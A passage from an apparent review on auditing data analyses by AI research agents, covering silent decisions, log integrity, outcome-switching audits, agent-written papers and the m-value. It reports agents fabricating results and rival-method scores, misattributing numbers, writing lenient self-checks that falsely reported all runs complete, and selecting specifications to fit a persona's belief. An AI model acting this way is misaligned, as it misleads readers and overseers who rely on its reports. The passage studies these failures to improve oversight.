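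A language model first separates the lines of each script that make an analytic decision from those that do not, such as lines that load files. It links each decision to any sentence in the write-up that describes it. A decision with no such sentence is a *silent decision*. The method then groups decisions that do the same thing under different names and collects rival options into *forks*, one for each analytic question. Two options go in different forks if the model judges that one competent analyst could do both in the same script.

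This produced 3,946 decisions, with 777 distinct options at 317 forks. About 7 to 9% of decisions were silent, which is one or two of the nearly 18 decisions in an average analysis. The write-ups were less informative than this rate suggests. Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the decisions in agents' scripts and 53% of those in human teams' scripts from the prose alone, presumably because many descriptions were too vague. When a write-up did mention a decision, the description matched the code 92% of the time for agents and 85% for human teams.

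The rate of silent decisions also depends on which model does the reading. Replacing one Claude model with another roughly doubled the rate, and nobody has established which reading is more accurate. The main structure of the map is more reliable. When Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the map, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached appeared again. The rare forks were unstable, and repeated attempts on identical input produced from 281 to 317 forks.

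The researchers also judged samples of the output without seeing the method's verdicts. Two human raters agreed on 82% of the pairs of options they compared, and two independent builds agreed on 85%. The raters noticed that some forks combined two separate choices, such as which variables to include and how to transform them. The whole exercise cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis, more than twice what Miao and colleagues paid an agent to produce one.

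A fixed checklist would have missed much of what the method found. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, who had collected the agents' analyses, used a list of standard decisions. That list had no counterpart for 60% of the most common decision points on Balaji and colleagues' map. Of the agents' choices, how they calculated the standard errors was most strongly associated with the final verdict. This choice can decide whether a result is significant without changing the estimated effect, so a reader who checks only the estimate would miss it. The association does not prove that the choice changed the verdicts, because agents that calculated standard errors differently also differed in other ways.

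ForkSCOPE reads the script and write-up an agent delivers, so it does not count the attempts the agent discarded. An auditor can use it to see which decisions the write-up should have mentioned and what other analysts chose for the same decisions. An agent that tried every option for a decision and kept the best one would look the same as an agent that tried only that option. Some of the agents had instructions to favour a particular conclusion, but most of the collection's reports still passed an AI review of their methods.

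### What readers do with the alternatives

Readers who see only one analysis seldom think of the others. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. Each participant considered two questions, one about children and extramarital affairs and one about fights between groups of capuchin monkeys. The researchers had nine defensible analyses of each question, with results ranging from negative to positive. For one question, participants saw only the analysis with the lowest or highest result. For the other, they saw either three or all nine analyses side by side, with a grid showing the choices behind each one.

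Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing the results. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards an extreme result, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means adopting it completely. People who saw several analyses scored 0.28 lower than those who did not (90% credible interval 0.15 to 0.41). Their final beliefs were also closer to the median of the nine analyses, though the size of this difference was very uncertain. They spent over two minutes longer on the results and found them harder to understand. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to add little, but the groups were too small to be sure.

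When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific control variable or model. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses but departed from the plan by excluding extreme scores after a few participants gave implausible answers. They also showed the single-analysis group the most extreme results available, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a result near the middle.

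The nine analyses came from human experts, although the researchers told participants that an AI had produced them. Such a map therefore shows what an agent could have done but not what it tried. With a log, the same grid could show the agent's actual attempts in order of result, with the reported one marked. A reviewer would probably learn more from seeing the reported result at the extreme end of 34 attempts than from reading that the agent considered several specifications. Access to a log may not be enough, however. Most participants in the study did not look beyond the choices on the screen, and a reviewer with thousands of lines of output might not either.

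### Tracing 1.92 million numbers

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest test of tracing reported numbers to their sources, a study by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) reports that the researchers have released the full archive, including code, reviews and chat logs, so outsiders can repeat these checks.

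Such a ledger is good protection against invented numbers, but it traces only the numbers that appear in the report. Suppose an agent trains a model with 20 random seeds and reports only the best score. The ledger correctly links that score to its file but omits the other 19 runs, so it can include every reported number and still cover just 5% of the attempts. To find the rest, an auditor has to list all the output files and look for those that no reported number uses.

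That works only if the files still exist. In one submission Maier describes, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Every number computed from the resulting file would trace back to it, but the file would contain no record of the failures. An agent editor found the problem by reading the code. It examined three submissions this way in 15 minutes and found that the code didn't match the claims in any of them.

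Referees that read only the text did much worse. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the weakness. According to Maier, the agent editor concluded that referees who see only the text can't distinguish a weakness the paper admits from one it conceals. This is a serious defect in a check for selective reporting, which is meant to detect missing disclosure. It would also discourage honesty, since an agent that listed its discarded attempts might get the same criticism as one that hid them.

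Running the code settled many of these disputes. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. The scripts overturned the study's headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. A referee's objection was therefore a good reason to run a test, but it did not reliably show that the conclusion would fail.

The agents also published many negative results instead of simply discarding them. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. This may be partly because studies with negative results earned the same credit as others. But an agent can report a negative main result and still be selective about which smaller findings it reports, and the ledger would not show that.

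### What the log leaves out

A user can defeat a log audit by running the agent many times and submitting only the best run, because that run's log contains no trace of the others. Requiring logs could encourage this, because they reveal repeated attempts within a run but not across runs. Records outside the user's control, such as the model provider's usage data, could show how many sessions the user started. These records would not include sessions on another provider's models, and a large number of sessions might have an innocent explanation.

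Logs can also be incomplete. Kim and colleagues capture an agent's actions through hooks, small programs that run whenever the agent starts or finishes a step, and warn that these may not catch every tool the agent uses. They therefore reconstruct the session from the full transcript and mark any part that their software does not recognise. An analysis that the user runs by hand in another window would not appear in either the hook records or the transcript.

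Logs are also easy to edit. When Luo and colleagues planted faults in code for their experiment, they changed the logs to match. Someone could remove evidence the same way. One defence is a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the contents. ForkSCOPE stores one whenever its user approves a stage of the work. If the software running an agent sent a hash of each log to an independent archive, later edits would be detectable. The hash would not reveal edits the agent made before the software computed it, so the agent should not have permission to change its own log.

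Even a complete and authentic log leaves the agent's motives uncertain. Agents often write down why they chose an analysis, but the stated reason may not be the real one. Kim and colleagues cite research on this problem as a reason to check actions and outputs instead of relying on explanations. GPT-6-Luna called its extra regressions on immigration a "breadth check", then led with the clearest estimate. The log can show that it saw all six estimates before choosing, but not what it would have chosen if a different estimate had been the clearest. Luo and colleagues could answer that kind of question because they changed the test scores and had the systems choose again.

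## Outcome-switching audits

An execution log shows what an agent did, but not necessarily what it set out to test. If the agent wrote a plan before it saw any results, an auditor can compare the plan with the report. Medical researchers developed this check to catch *outcome switching*, which means reporting different outcomes from those in the plan without disclosing the change. P-curve and the excess-significance test require a batch of reports, but an outcome-switching audit can find a problem in a single report because the plan specifies which results the report should include.

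### How auditors classify outcomes

An outcome in a clinical trial is something the researchers measure at a stated time, such as blood pressure after 12 weeks. Most trials have one or two *primary* outcomes, which determine the main conclusion, and a longer list of *secondary* ones. Laws and journal policies in many countries require researchers to list both kinds in a public registry before the trial starts. ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry, keeps every version of an entry, so an auditor can look up the plan as it stood before the first patient enrolled.

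The auditor then looks for each planned outcome in the published paper. An outcome is *reported* if its result appears in the paper with the planned rank, and *missing* if the paper contains no result for it. It is *demoted* if it was primary in the plan but is secondary in the paper, and *promoted* if the reverse is true. An outcome that appears only in the paper is *silently added*, unless the researchers state there that they chose it later.

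Each time point counts as a separate outcome, because a treatment may look better at one time than at another. If the plan lists pain at 12 weeks and the paper reports it only at 6 weeks, the auditor records one missing outcome and one silently added outcome.

### COMPare and the journals' objections

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) audited all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They took the planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began, or from the registry if no such protocol was public. Two researchers extracted the outcomes for each trial and a senior colleague repeated the work, which took between one and seven hours per trial.

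The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new, an average of more than five per trial. In 58 of the 67 trials (87%), the team found at least one breach of CONSORT, a reporting guideline that all five journals were listed as endorsing. The average plan named about 14 outcomes, and leaving out one secondary outcome counted as a breach, so the 87% figure sounds worse than it is. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome.

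The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* published 80% of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days.

COMPare allowed for legitimate changes of plan, since it counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, whatever the reason. Some editors nonetheless objected that researchers often have good reasons to change a plan, and those at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". The papers COMPare checked declared only 14% of the outcomes they had added.

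The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could find the changes by comparing the article with the registration and the protocol. This is a limited form of disclosure, because few readers will spend hours making that comparison. Even among reviewers for medical journals, only 34% had examined a trial's registry information in the previous two years, according to a survey cited in *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026).

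The editors had a stronger argument when they said registry entries were vague or out of date. COMPare had to rely on the registry for 38 of the 67 trials because no pre-trial protocol was public. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period. In such a case nobody can be certain which outcomes the researchers switched from, but the paper should still have mentioned the conflict.

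Many trial authors also replied, mostly in *The Lancet*. According to Goldacre and colleagues, most of these replies showed further misunderstandings of correct reporting.

Some disputes were about whether two descriptions meant the same outcome. One hepatitis trial had planned to report how many patients had no detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* insisted that the paper had done so, but they were looking at results from the fourth week of a 12-week treatment. The audit team learned of two mistakes of its own among 756 discrepancies, although that counts only mistakes that somebody pointed out.

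COMPare did not examine whether the switches made the results look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite eight earlier studies that did, which found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials. The review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a study of stroke trials in which papers with negative findings tended to omit planned outcomes, and papers with positive findings tended to add new ones. In *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, 23 of 101 trials had switched a primary outcome, and none of the papers mentioned it. The researchers could judge the effect of the switch in 16 of the 23 trials, and it favoured a significant result in 6.

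Outcome switching does not prove that anyone picked the better result. In human research, an auditor often can't check whether this happened because the results for the missing outcomes may exist only on the researchers' computers, but an agent's log should contain them.

### An agent with its plan on file

Suppose an agent analyses a trial of a job-support programme. Before opening the data, it saves a plan with employment as the primary outcome and earnings as the secondary, both at 12 months. Its log shows that it then tested nine outcomes, but its report describes only one, a fall in psychological distress at 6 months (p = 0.018).

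| Outcome tested | p-value in the log | Plan | Report | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 12 months | 0.41 | Primary | Absent | Missing |
| Earnings, 12 months | 0.22 | Secondary | Absent | Missing |
| Distress, 6 months | 0.018 | Absent | Main finding | Silently added |
| Distress, 12 months | 0.27 | Absent | Absent | Unplanned and unreported |
| Employment, 6 months | 0.35 | Absent | Absent | Unplanned and unreported |
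| Earnings, 6 months | 0.63 | Absent | Absent | Unplanned and unreported |
| Hours worked, 12 months | 0.09 | Absent | Absent | Unplanned and unreported |
| Debt, 6 months | 0.52 | Absent | Absent | Unplanned and unreported |
| Debt, 12 months | 0.71 | Absent | Absent | Unplanned and unreported |

An audit of a human trial has no category for the last six outcomes, because they appear in neither the plan nor the paper. They still weaken the finding. An auditor with only the plan and the report would know of three outcomes, and correcting the p-value for three independent tests raises it from 0.018 to 0.053. Correcting for all nine raises it to 0.15.

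The plan also shows that the agent started with a particular question, and the log records that the test of that question gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.41. Someone reading only the log would see nine tests and might assume that the agent was exploring without a question.

If the agent had led with earnings and moved employment to a table at the end, earnings would count as promoted and employment as demoted. Both would be reported, but a reader would still be misled about what the analysis was designed to test.

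Now suppose the report gave the results for employment and earnings, then described distress at 6 months as the strongest of seven further outcomes. The report would pass under COMPare's rule because it declares the addition. The distress finding would be no stronger than before, but a reader would know to correct for nine tests.

The log might instead contain no test of employment. The outcome would still be missing from the report, but the agent would have failed to do the work rather than hidden the result. This difference matters a great deal in the papers that agents write.

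### Plans, logs and papers in agent-written research

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code in a setting they call ResearchArena. Each agent wrote 39 papers across 13 areas of computer science, choosing its own ideas and writing an experimental plan before running anything. Two of the researchers then inspected each of the 117 papers together with its files.

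They recorded a *plan/execution mismatch* when the code did not match the plan, for example when it never ran a rival method that the plan named. They separately recorded whether the paper's results or its description of the method contradicted its own files.

| Agent | Average number of planned experiments | Execution departed from the plan | Paper contradicted its files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.7 | 21% | 5% |
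| Claude Code | 10.6 | 18% | 31% |
| Kimi Code | 13.2 | 33% | 77% |

Of the 117 papers, 28 (24%) had a plan/execution mismatch. Zhang and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's high rate to overambitious plans. That may be right, but Claude Code planned almost twice as many experiments as Codex and departed from its plans slightly less often. The difference between Kimi Code's 13 mismatches and Claude Code's 7 is also small enough to be due to chance.

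Codex departed from its plans about as often as Claude Code, but only two of its papers contradicted their files, compared with 12 of Claude Code's. An agent can therefore abandon part of its plan and still accurately describe what it ran. An audit that compared only the plan with the code would miss most of the difference between these agents.

Neither column measures selective reporting directly. In the examples of plan/execution mismatch, the agent never ran the experiments, so it had no unfavourable result to hide. Kimi Code's contradictions included fabricated results and fabricated scores for rival methods that it had never run.

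A later and harder test produced more failures. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to suggest unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, with no time limit. GPT-6-Astra then judged the 135 resulting papers, along with their code and logs, against rules the agents had received in advance. It failed 114 papers on the integrity check, for which breaking a single integrity rule was enough.

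A paper could fail for more than one reason. Ninety did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. In 23, the agent had used held-out data during development, which can be a form of selection. Only two presented hard-coded results as if the agent had computed them.

*Beyond fabrication* also breaks the same verdicts down by rule. Papers failed the rule against selective reporting in 5% of checks, the rule on following the stated method in 27%, and the rule on agreement between paper and code in 52%. Many failures were mundane, such as a paper that claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine, and another that claimed 400 rounds of training when the log showed 320.

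The researchers also traced individual numbers by hand. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or a rival method. After weighting the sample to represent all the papers' numbers, they estimated the share of such misattributed numbers at 81%. They found no source for the other six, though that doesn't prove the agents made them up.

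Most of the 114 failures therefore look more like careless or inaccurate reporting than selection or wholesale invention. But some selection may be hidden among the misattributed numbers. In one recurring error, the paper reported the result of a single seed as the average over several. If that seed was the best one, the error misleads readers in the same way as selective reporting. The labels record where each number came from, but not whether the mistake made the agent's method look better.

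The 5% could also be too low because the judge needed records to detect selection. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate versions of required files or records, such as timestamped plans written before the evaluation, logs for each seed and lists of attempted work. If an agent kept no list of its failed attempts, it would have been hard for the judge to detect that the agent had left them out.

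The total of 114 also depends partly on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Claude Opus 5.5 graded 30 of the submissions and passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed 6 of the same 30. Nobody checked which judge was closer to a human expert.

One case from *Into the Unknown* shows why an auditor should work from the original plan. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes each, but its launch script included them at only one size. The agent then wrote a program to check for completeness against the launch script. The program reported that all 41 runs had finished, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues found such lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 runs they examined by hand.

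### Language models as auditors

Since a manual audit can take hours, several groups have tried to automate it. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models compare the registry entry from before each of 150 trials with the latest version, which included results. The system took the majority answer, and human raters judged whether it was right.

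It found 195 of 203 missing outcomes and 422 of 431 added ones, as well as every promotion and demotion. Each model cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial.

The system also detected changes in how researchers defined an outcome. It found 97% of the outcomes whose definitions had changed, and 95% of those it flagged really had changed. The second figure is high partly because 689 of the 821 outcomes had changed, often only by gaining detail, so flagging every outcome would have been right 84% of the time. The published figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about a quarter of the unchanged outcomes. With the same error rates, if only a tenth of outcomes had changed, fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

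The human raters could see one model's answers while making their own judgements, which may have made the system look more accurate. The task was also easier than a full audit, because registry entries list each outcome in a separate field. A published paper may define an outcome in its methods section and give the result in a table 10 pages later.

Smaller models did worse on a simpler task. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether open models could detect if a planned outcome and a reported outcome were the same. The best model had an F1 score of 0.75, and a majority vote of three models raised this to 0.78. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

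Cummins and colleagues developed RegCheck, a tool that compares registrations with papers. The user chooses what to check, such as the primary outcome or the sample size. The software finds the most relevant passages in both documents, and a language model classifies them as showing a deviation, showing no deviation or giving insufficient evidence. RegCheck links each verdict to quotations so that a person can check it. In a made-up example, RegCheck reports a deviation because the plan names the average change in blood sugar, but the paper reports the share of patients who got below a threshold.

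Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating the tool and do not give an accuracy figure. In their example, the software can't find a planned secondary outcome in the paper and returns "insufficient evidence", because the result may be in a supplement. This caution is sensible, but it means a person has to resolve the missing outcomes, which are often the unfavourable ones.

Agents could make the comparison easier by saving their plans as structured files with one entry per outcome, much like a registry entry, and using the same names in their code and results. A simple program could then list the missing and added outcomes, leaving only the changed definitions for a language model or a person to judge. None of these studies has measured how accurate such an audit would be.

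### Vague plans and late plans

An audit cannot be more precise than the plan. Suppose the agent in the job-support example had planned only to test whether the programme "improves participants' lives". All nine of its outcomes fit that description, so the audit would count distress at 6 months as reported and nothing as missing.

Plans this loose are common in human research. Ying and colleagues counted an outcome as completely defined only if its registration gave details such as the measuring instrument, any cutoff, and whether the researchers would analyse the result as a number or a category. Just 13% of the outcomes registered before the trials met this standard. When a plan leaves such details open, an auditor can't tell whether the researchers filled them in before or after seeing the results.

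Even a plan that names a precise outcome leaves room for selection. An agent that plans to test employment at 12 months can try 30 combinations of control variables and exclusions, then report the best result. An outcome-switching audit won't catch this, because the reported outcome matches the plan. The plan also needs to state the whole specification and what result would count as support. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code sometimes loosened its criterion for support.

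A plan written after the results is worse than a vague one, because it can match the report perfectly. In the colorectal cancer study, 49 of the 101 trials had registered retrospectively. An auditor who ignored the registration dates could find no outcome switching even if the researchers had copied their favourite outcome into the registry after seeing the results.

With an agent, the auditor can check the order of events in the log. The agent should have saved the plan before it ran any command that revealed how the outcomes differed between groups. The date on the plan file is weak evidence by itself, because the agent may be able to change it.

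But a user could let an agent explore the data, note that distress at 6 months gave the clearest result, then start a new session and ask a second agent to plan a test of that outcome. The second agent would write its plan before accessing the data and follow it exactly. Its plan, log and report would all agree, even though its p-value of 0.018 was the lowest of nine.

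## Comparing a result with the other analyses that could have been reported

Anyone who has the data can run the other analyses and see where the reported result falls among them, even when the agent's plan and log contain no trace of a user's earlier search. *Multiverse analysis* means running every defensible specification for a question and reporting all the results together. A *specification curve* plots those results from lowest to highest, with marks under each one showing which choices produced it.

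Three outcomes, four samples, five sets of control variables and two statistical models give 120 possible specifications. Researchers have usually listed the options by hand, which is slow and limits the specification curve to the options one person thinks of. Independent runs of an agent can supply the options instead.

### How much agents differ without pressure

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents (100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6) the same ten years of trading data on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. The agents worked in isolation and had no reason to prefer any answer. Each tested whether six properties of the market had changed between 2015 and 2024.

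The agents nearly agreed when the instructions defined the quantity precisely. All 150 found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices had shrunk, and the middle half of their estimates spanned only 0.43 percentage points a year. The question about daily trading volume did not specify a unit. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both answers were right, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period. The choice of unit explained 95% of the variation in these estimates.

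The two models also tended to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents calculated how well one price change predicts the next, while every Opus agent compared how much prices varied over short and long intervals. A set of analyses from one model can therefore leave out most of the analyses another model would run.

Written reviews by other AI agents did not reduce the spread. Many agents revised their work after the reviews, but in no consistent direction. Reading the five top-rated reports had a much larger effect, though the changes were not always sensible. Of the 90 agents that had measured volume in dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation. Agreement among agents that have seen each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

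AI agents can disagree even when the question is precise. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, told agents exactly which quantity to estimate, then ran four models 4,946 times in total on three datasets. An AI auditor read the full transcripts and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. One question was whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely. For this question, the estimates that passed the audit ranged from negative to positive, and the p-values varied widely even when the prompt was neutral.

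Telling the agents to search for supporting specifications had a much larger effect than telling them that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, which made only a modest difference. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical prompt and the one that pushed hardest for support. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the prompt that pushed hardest and 23% under the neutral one, so it caught only some of this searching.

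The spread of estimates can also be small. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented analysis of the red-card data and let them make the choices the team had not documented. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, so those choices had little influence on that result.

### Opposing beliefs, opposing conclusions

Miao and colleagues found a much larger effect of belief. They gave agents running Sonnet 4.6 four questions on which human researchers disagree: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, they wrote two *personas*, short descriptions of a scientist with a firm belief. On immigration and coffee, the two scientists disagreed about the direction of the effect. On the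 other two questions, one believed there was an effect and the other doubted it.

Twenty agents received each persona, which produced 160 final reports in total. Each report described one of the 100 specifications its agent had tried. Every persona ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none included a request for a particular result.

The agents' reports differed in line with their personas on all four questions. On immigration, the average estimates of the two groups differed by 0.020. For each additional percentage point of immigrants in the population, the groups' estimates of the change in welfare support were 2 percentage points apart. Among 42 human teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey data, the gap was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. The other three questions had no comparable set of human teams.

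Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relationship with welfare support. The personas' estimates still differed by 0.008, so analytic choices can produce a gap without any signal in the data. A gap also remained when the researchers fixed the outcome and the measure of immigration in advance, and when they replaced Claude Code with Codex running GPT-5.4.

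These results are hard to reconcile with other experiments. A stated belief barely changed the agents' estimates in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment on the same question, and it had only a modest effect in Bertran and colleagues' runs. Miao and colleagues' design may explain part of the difference. They required 100 specifications from each agent, which gave it many results to choose from. They did not instruct the agents to reach a particular answer, but their prompt opened each of the ten rounds with "Recall your perspective on this research question," which reminded the agents of the answer their persona would prefer.

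### Exploration and selection

Because the agents logged every specification, Miao and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. In the first round, agents with opposing personas produced nearly identical average estimates on all four questions. The gap widened over the next nine rounds, as each agent saw its earlier results and decided what to try next. The researchers call this growth *exploration*. The estimates that the agents finally reported were further apart than the tenth-round averages, and the researchers call this additional distance *selection*.

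Suppose the gap is 0.001 in the first round, 0.011 in the tenth and 0.020 in the final reports. Exploration then adds 0.010 to the gap and selection adds 0.009. In the actual experiment, both added substantially to the gap on every question.

The term "exploration" makes the earlier stage sound too innocent, because an agent that switches to a different measure after getting an unwelcome estimate is also responding to its results. Many of its 100 specifications may already lean towards its persona's view before it picks one.

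On the immigration question, for example, specifications that used the share of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those that used migration flows tended to give positive ones. The odds that an agent used flows were 2.2 times as high with the pro-immigration persona as with the anti-immigration one.

The agents gave defensible reasons for their choices. One agent with a pro-immigration persona suspected that its small negative estimates reflected lasting differences between countries, so it decided to look at changes within each country instead. An agent with an anti-immigration persona treated almost identical estimates as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. Specifications with the first agent's adjustment were somewhat less likely to give a positive estimate, so on average the adjustment did not favour that agent's side.

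### What reviewers made of the reports

Most of the opposing reports passed review. A separate agent first repaired errors in the analyses, particularly in how they calculated uncertainty. GPT-5.4 then read a summary of each report and passed 137 of the 160 (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed a sample of 40 reports, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). The summaries described only the chosen specification, about as fully as a published paper would.

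These pass rates show that the reports were hard to fault, but not that the reviewers could tell good analyses from bad ones. Their instructions were to pass anything a competent researcher could defend as one reasonable approach. The human reviewers often disagreed. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%), but two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would also agree about 70% of the time.

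### The m-value

If reports on both sides of a question pass review, it helps to know how each one compares with the other defensible analyses. Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value* for this purpose. Let t be the reported result, and let T be the result of a specification drawn at random from the defensible ones and run on the same data. Then

m = 2 min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}.

An m-value describes how the result varies across analyses of a fixed dataset, whereas a p-value describes how the result of a fixed analysis would vary across new datasets. The result can be an estimated effect or a z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. The m-value doubles the smaller tail probability to allow for extreme results in either direction, as a two-sided p-value does. If an analyst chose a defensible specification at random, m would be equally likely to fall anywhere between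 0 and 1, so it would fall below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

Nobody can list every defensible specification, so Miao and colleagues use agents to produce a sample of them. They call the procedure the *Agentic Bootstrap*:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
2. Twenty independent agents receive each persona. Every agent tries 100 specifications and logs them all, which gives about 6,000.
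3. Other agents repair and review the specifications and discard those with serious errors.
4. The auditor calculates the share of the remaining results at or below the reported one and the share at or above it, then doubles the smaller share.

On the immigration question, 4,392 specifications remained. The 60 runs cost about $100 in total, and the reference set can be reused for any number of reports on that question.

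Suppose this procedure yields 400 defensible specifications for the job-support trial, and a report describes a rise in employment with a z-statistic of 2.6 (p = 0.009). If 8 of the 400 reach 2.6, the upper share is 2% and m is 0.04. The result is significant, but few other defensible analyses produce one as strong. If 120 of the 400 reached 2.6, m would be 0.60 and the result would be typical.

With 400 independent specifications, the standard error of that 0.04 would be about 0.014. The real uncertainty is larger because specifications from the same run resemble one another, so Miao and colleagues estimate it by resampling whole runs.

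In their immigration curve, 71% of the estimates were negative, but the middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. One report could therefore give a strongly significant negative effect and another a significant positive one without either result having an m-value below 0.05. The middle 95% of the effect sizes covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. Some of that width is probably sampling noise, since specifications that use fewer countries or years give less precise estimates.

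### Human analyses on the agents' curve

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If these analyses had been random draws from the agents' specifications, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. In fact, 13.5% and 1.8% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' analyses. One human analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, so about 1.5% of the agents' specifications gave a result at least that negative.

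The researchers consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting. However, the 42 teams reported an average of 21 analyses each, so most of the 897 analyses were not findings that a team had chosen to present alone. Another possible explanation is that people analyse data differently from agents. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent had used.

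Another possible explanation is that the agents' specifications were repaired and reviewed, while the only filter Miao and colleagues describe for the human analyses is that they had a usable z-statistic. A human team that underestimated its standard errors would get an extreme z-statistic, and so a small m-value, without choosing among results. The 13.5% therefore shows that the human results were unusual compared with the agents' results, but it does not show why.

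### Unusual but sound, typical but selected

An m-value depends on which prompts and models produced the reference set. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extreme anti-immigration persona could make a very negative result look normal, even though the data and the report stayed the same. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say that anyone who reports an m-value should fix and disclose the procedure.

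They also rebuilt their reference set with Codex and GPT-5.4. The two sets ranked the human analyses in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of them. But the sets disagreed on the other 7%, which is about half as many analyses as the first set had flagged, so whether a particular analysis is flagged can easily depend on the model.

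Different models can also all omit the same method. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated trends by fitting a regression over time. None calculated the change from one period to the next, as 58% of teams did in the human study on which Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment. A reference set built from those agents' analyses would leave out the most common human method, which alone could make a human result look extreme.

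Even with a complete reference set, an unusual analysis may be the best one. If only 2 specifications in 100 adjust for an important difference between the groups, their results may be far from the rest and closer to the truth. The m-value gives every specification in the set equal weight, so it measures how common a result is, not how good the analysis was. A small m-value is a reason to ask why the analyst made those choices, which may have been justified.

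Conversely, a result can have a large m-value even if someone chose it for its direction. In Gao and Xiao's data, someone who wanted to show that trading was declining could count shares. About 30 of the 150 estimates are at or below the typical result of the 60 agents that did so, which makes its m-value about 0.4. An invented claim that volume had not changed would have an m-value of about 0.8, because it would fall between the two clusters, where there were few estimates. The formula uses only the share of results on each side, so the m-value doesn't reflect that almost no agents got the reported result.

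The m-value also often misses short searches. Suppose an agent draws independent specifications from the reference set and reports the one most favourable to a particular side. The m-value will be below 0.05 only 14% of the time with 6 attempts, 40% with 20, and 92% with 100. In the job-support example, the fall in distress was the most extreme of nine results. Compared with those nine alone, its m-value is 2/9, or 0.22, the smallest that nine specifications can produce.

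### Personas and newer models

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts. In the released data file, they found respondents assigned to the wrong countries and outcome columns that contained the wrong survey questions, so they rebuilt the file from the original sources. They suspect that the errors arose when the file was prepared for release, because Sonnet 4.6 gave results close to the published ones with both the released and the rebuilt file.

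| Model | Anti-immigration agents reporting a significant negative effect | Pro-immigration agents reporting a significant positive effect | Difference in average z-statistic, anti minus pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original experiment | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 | −4.2 |
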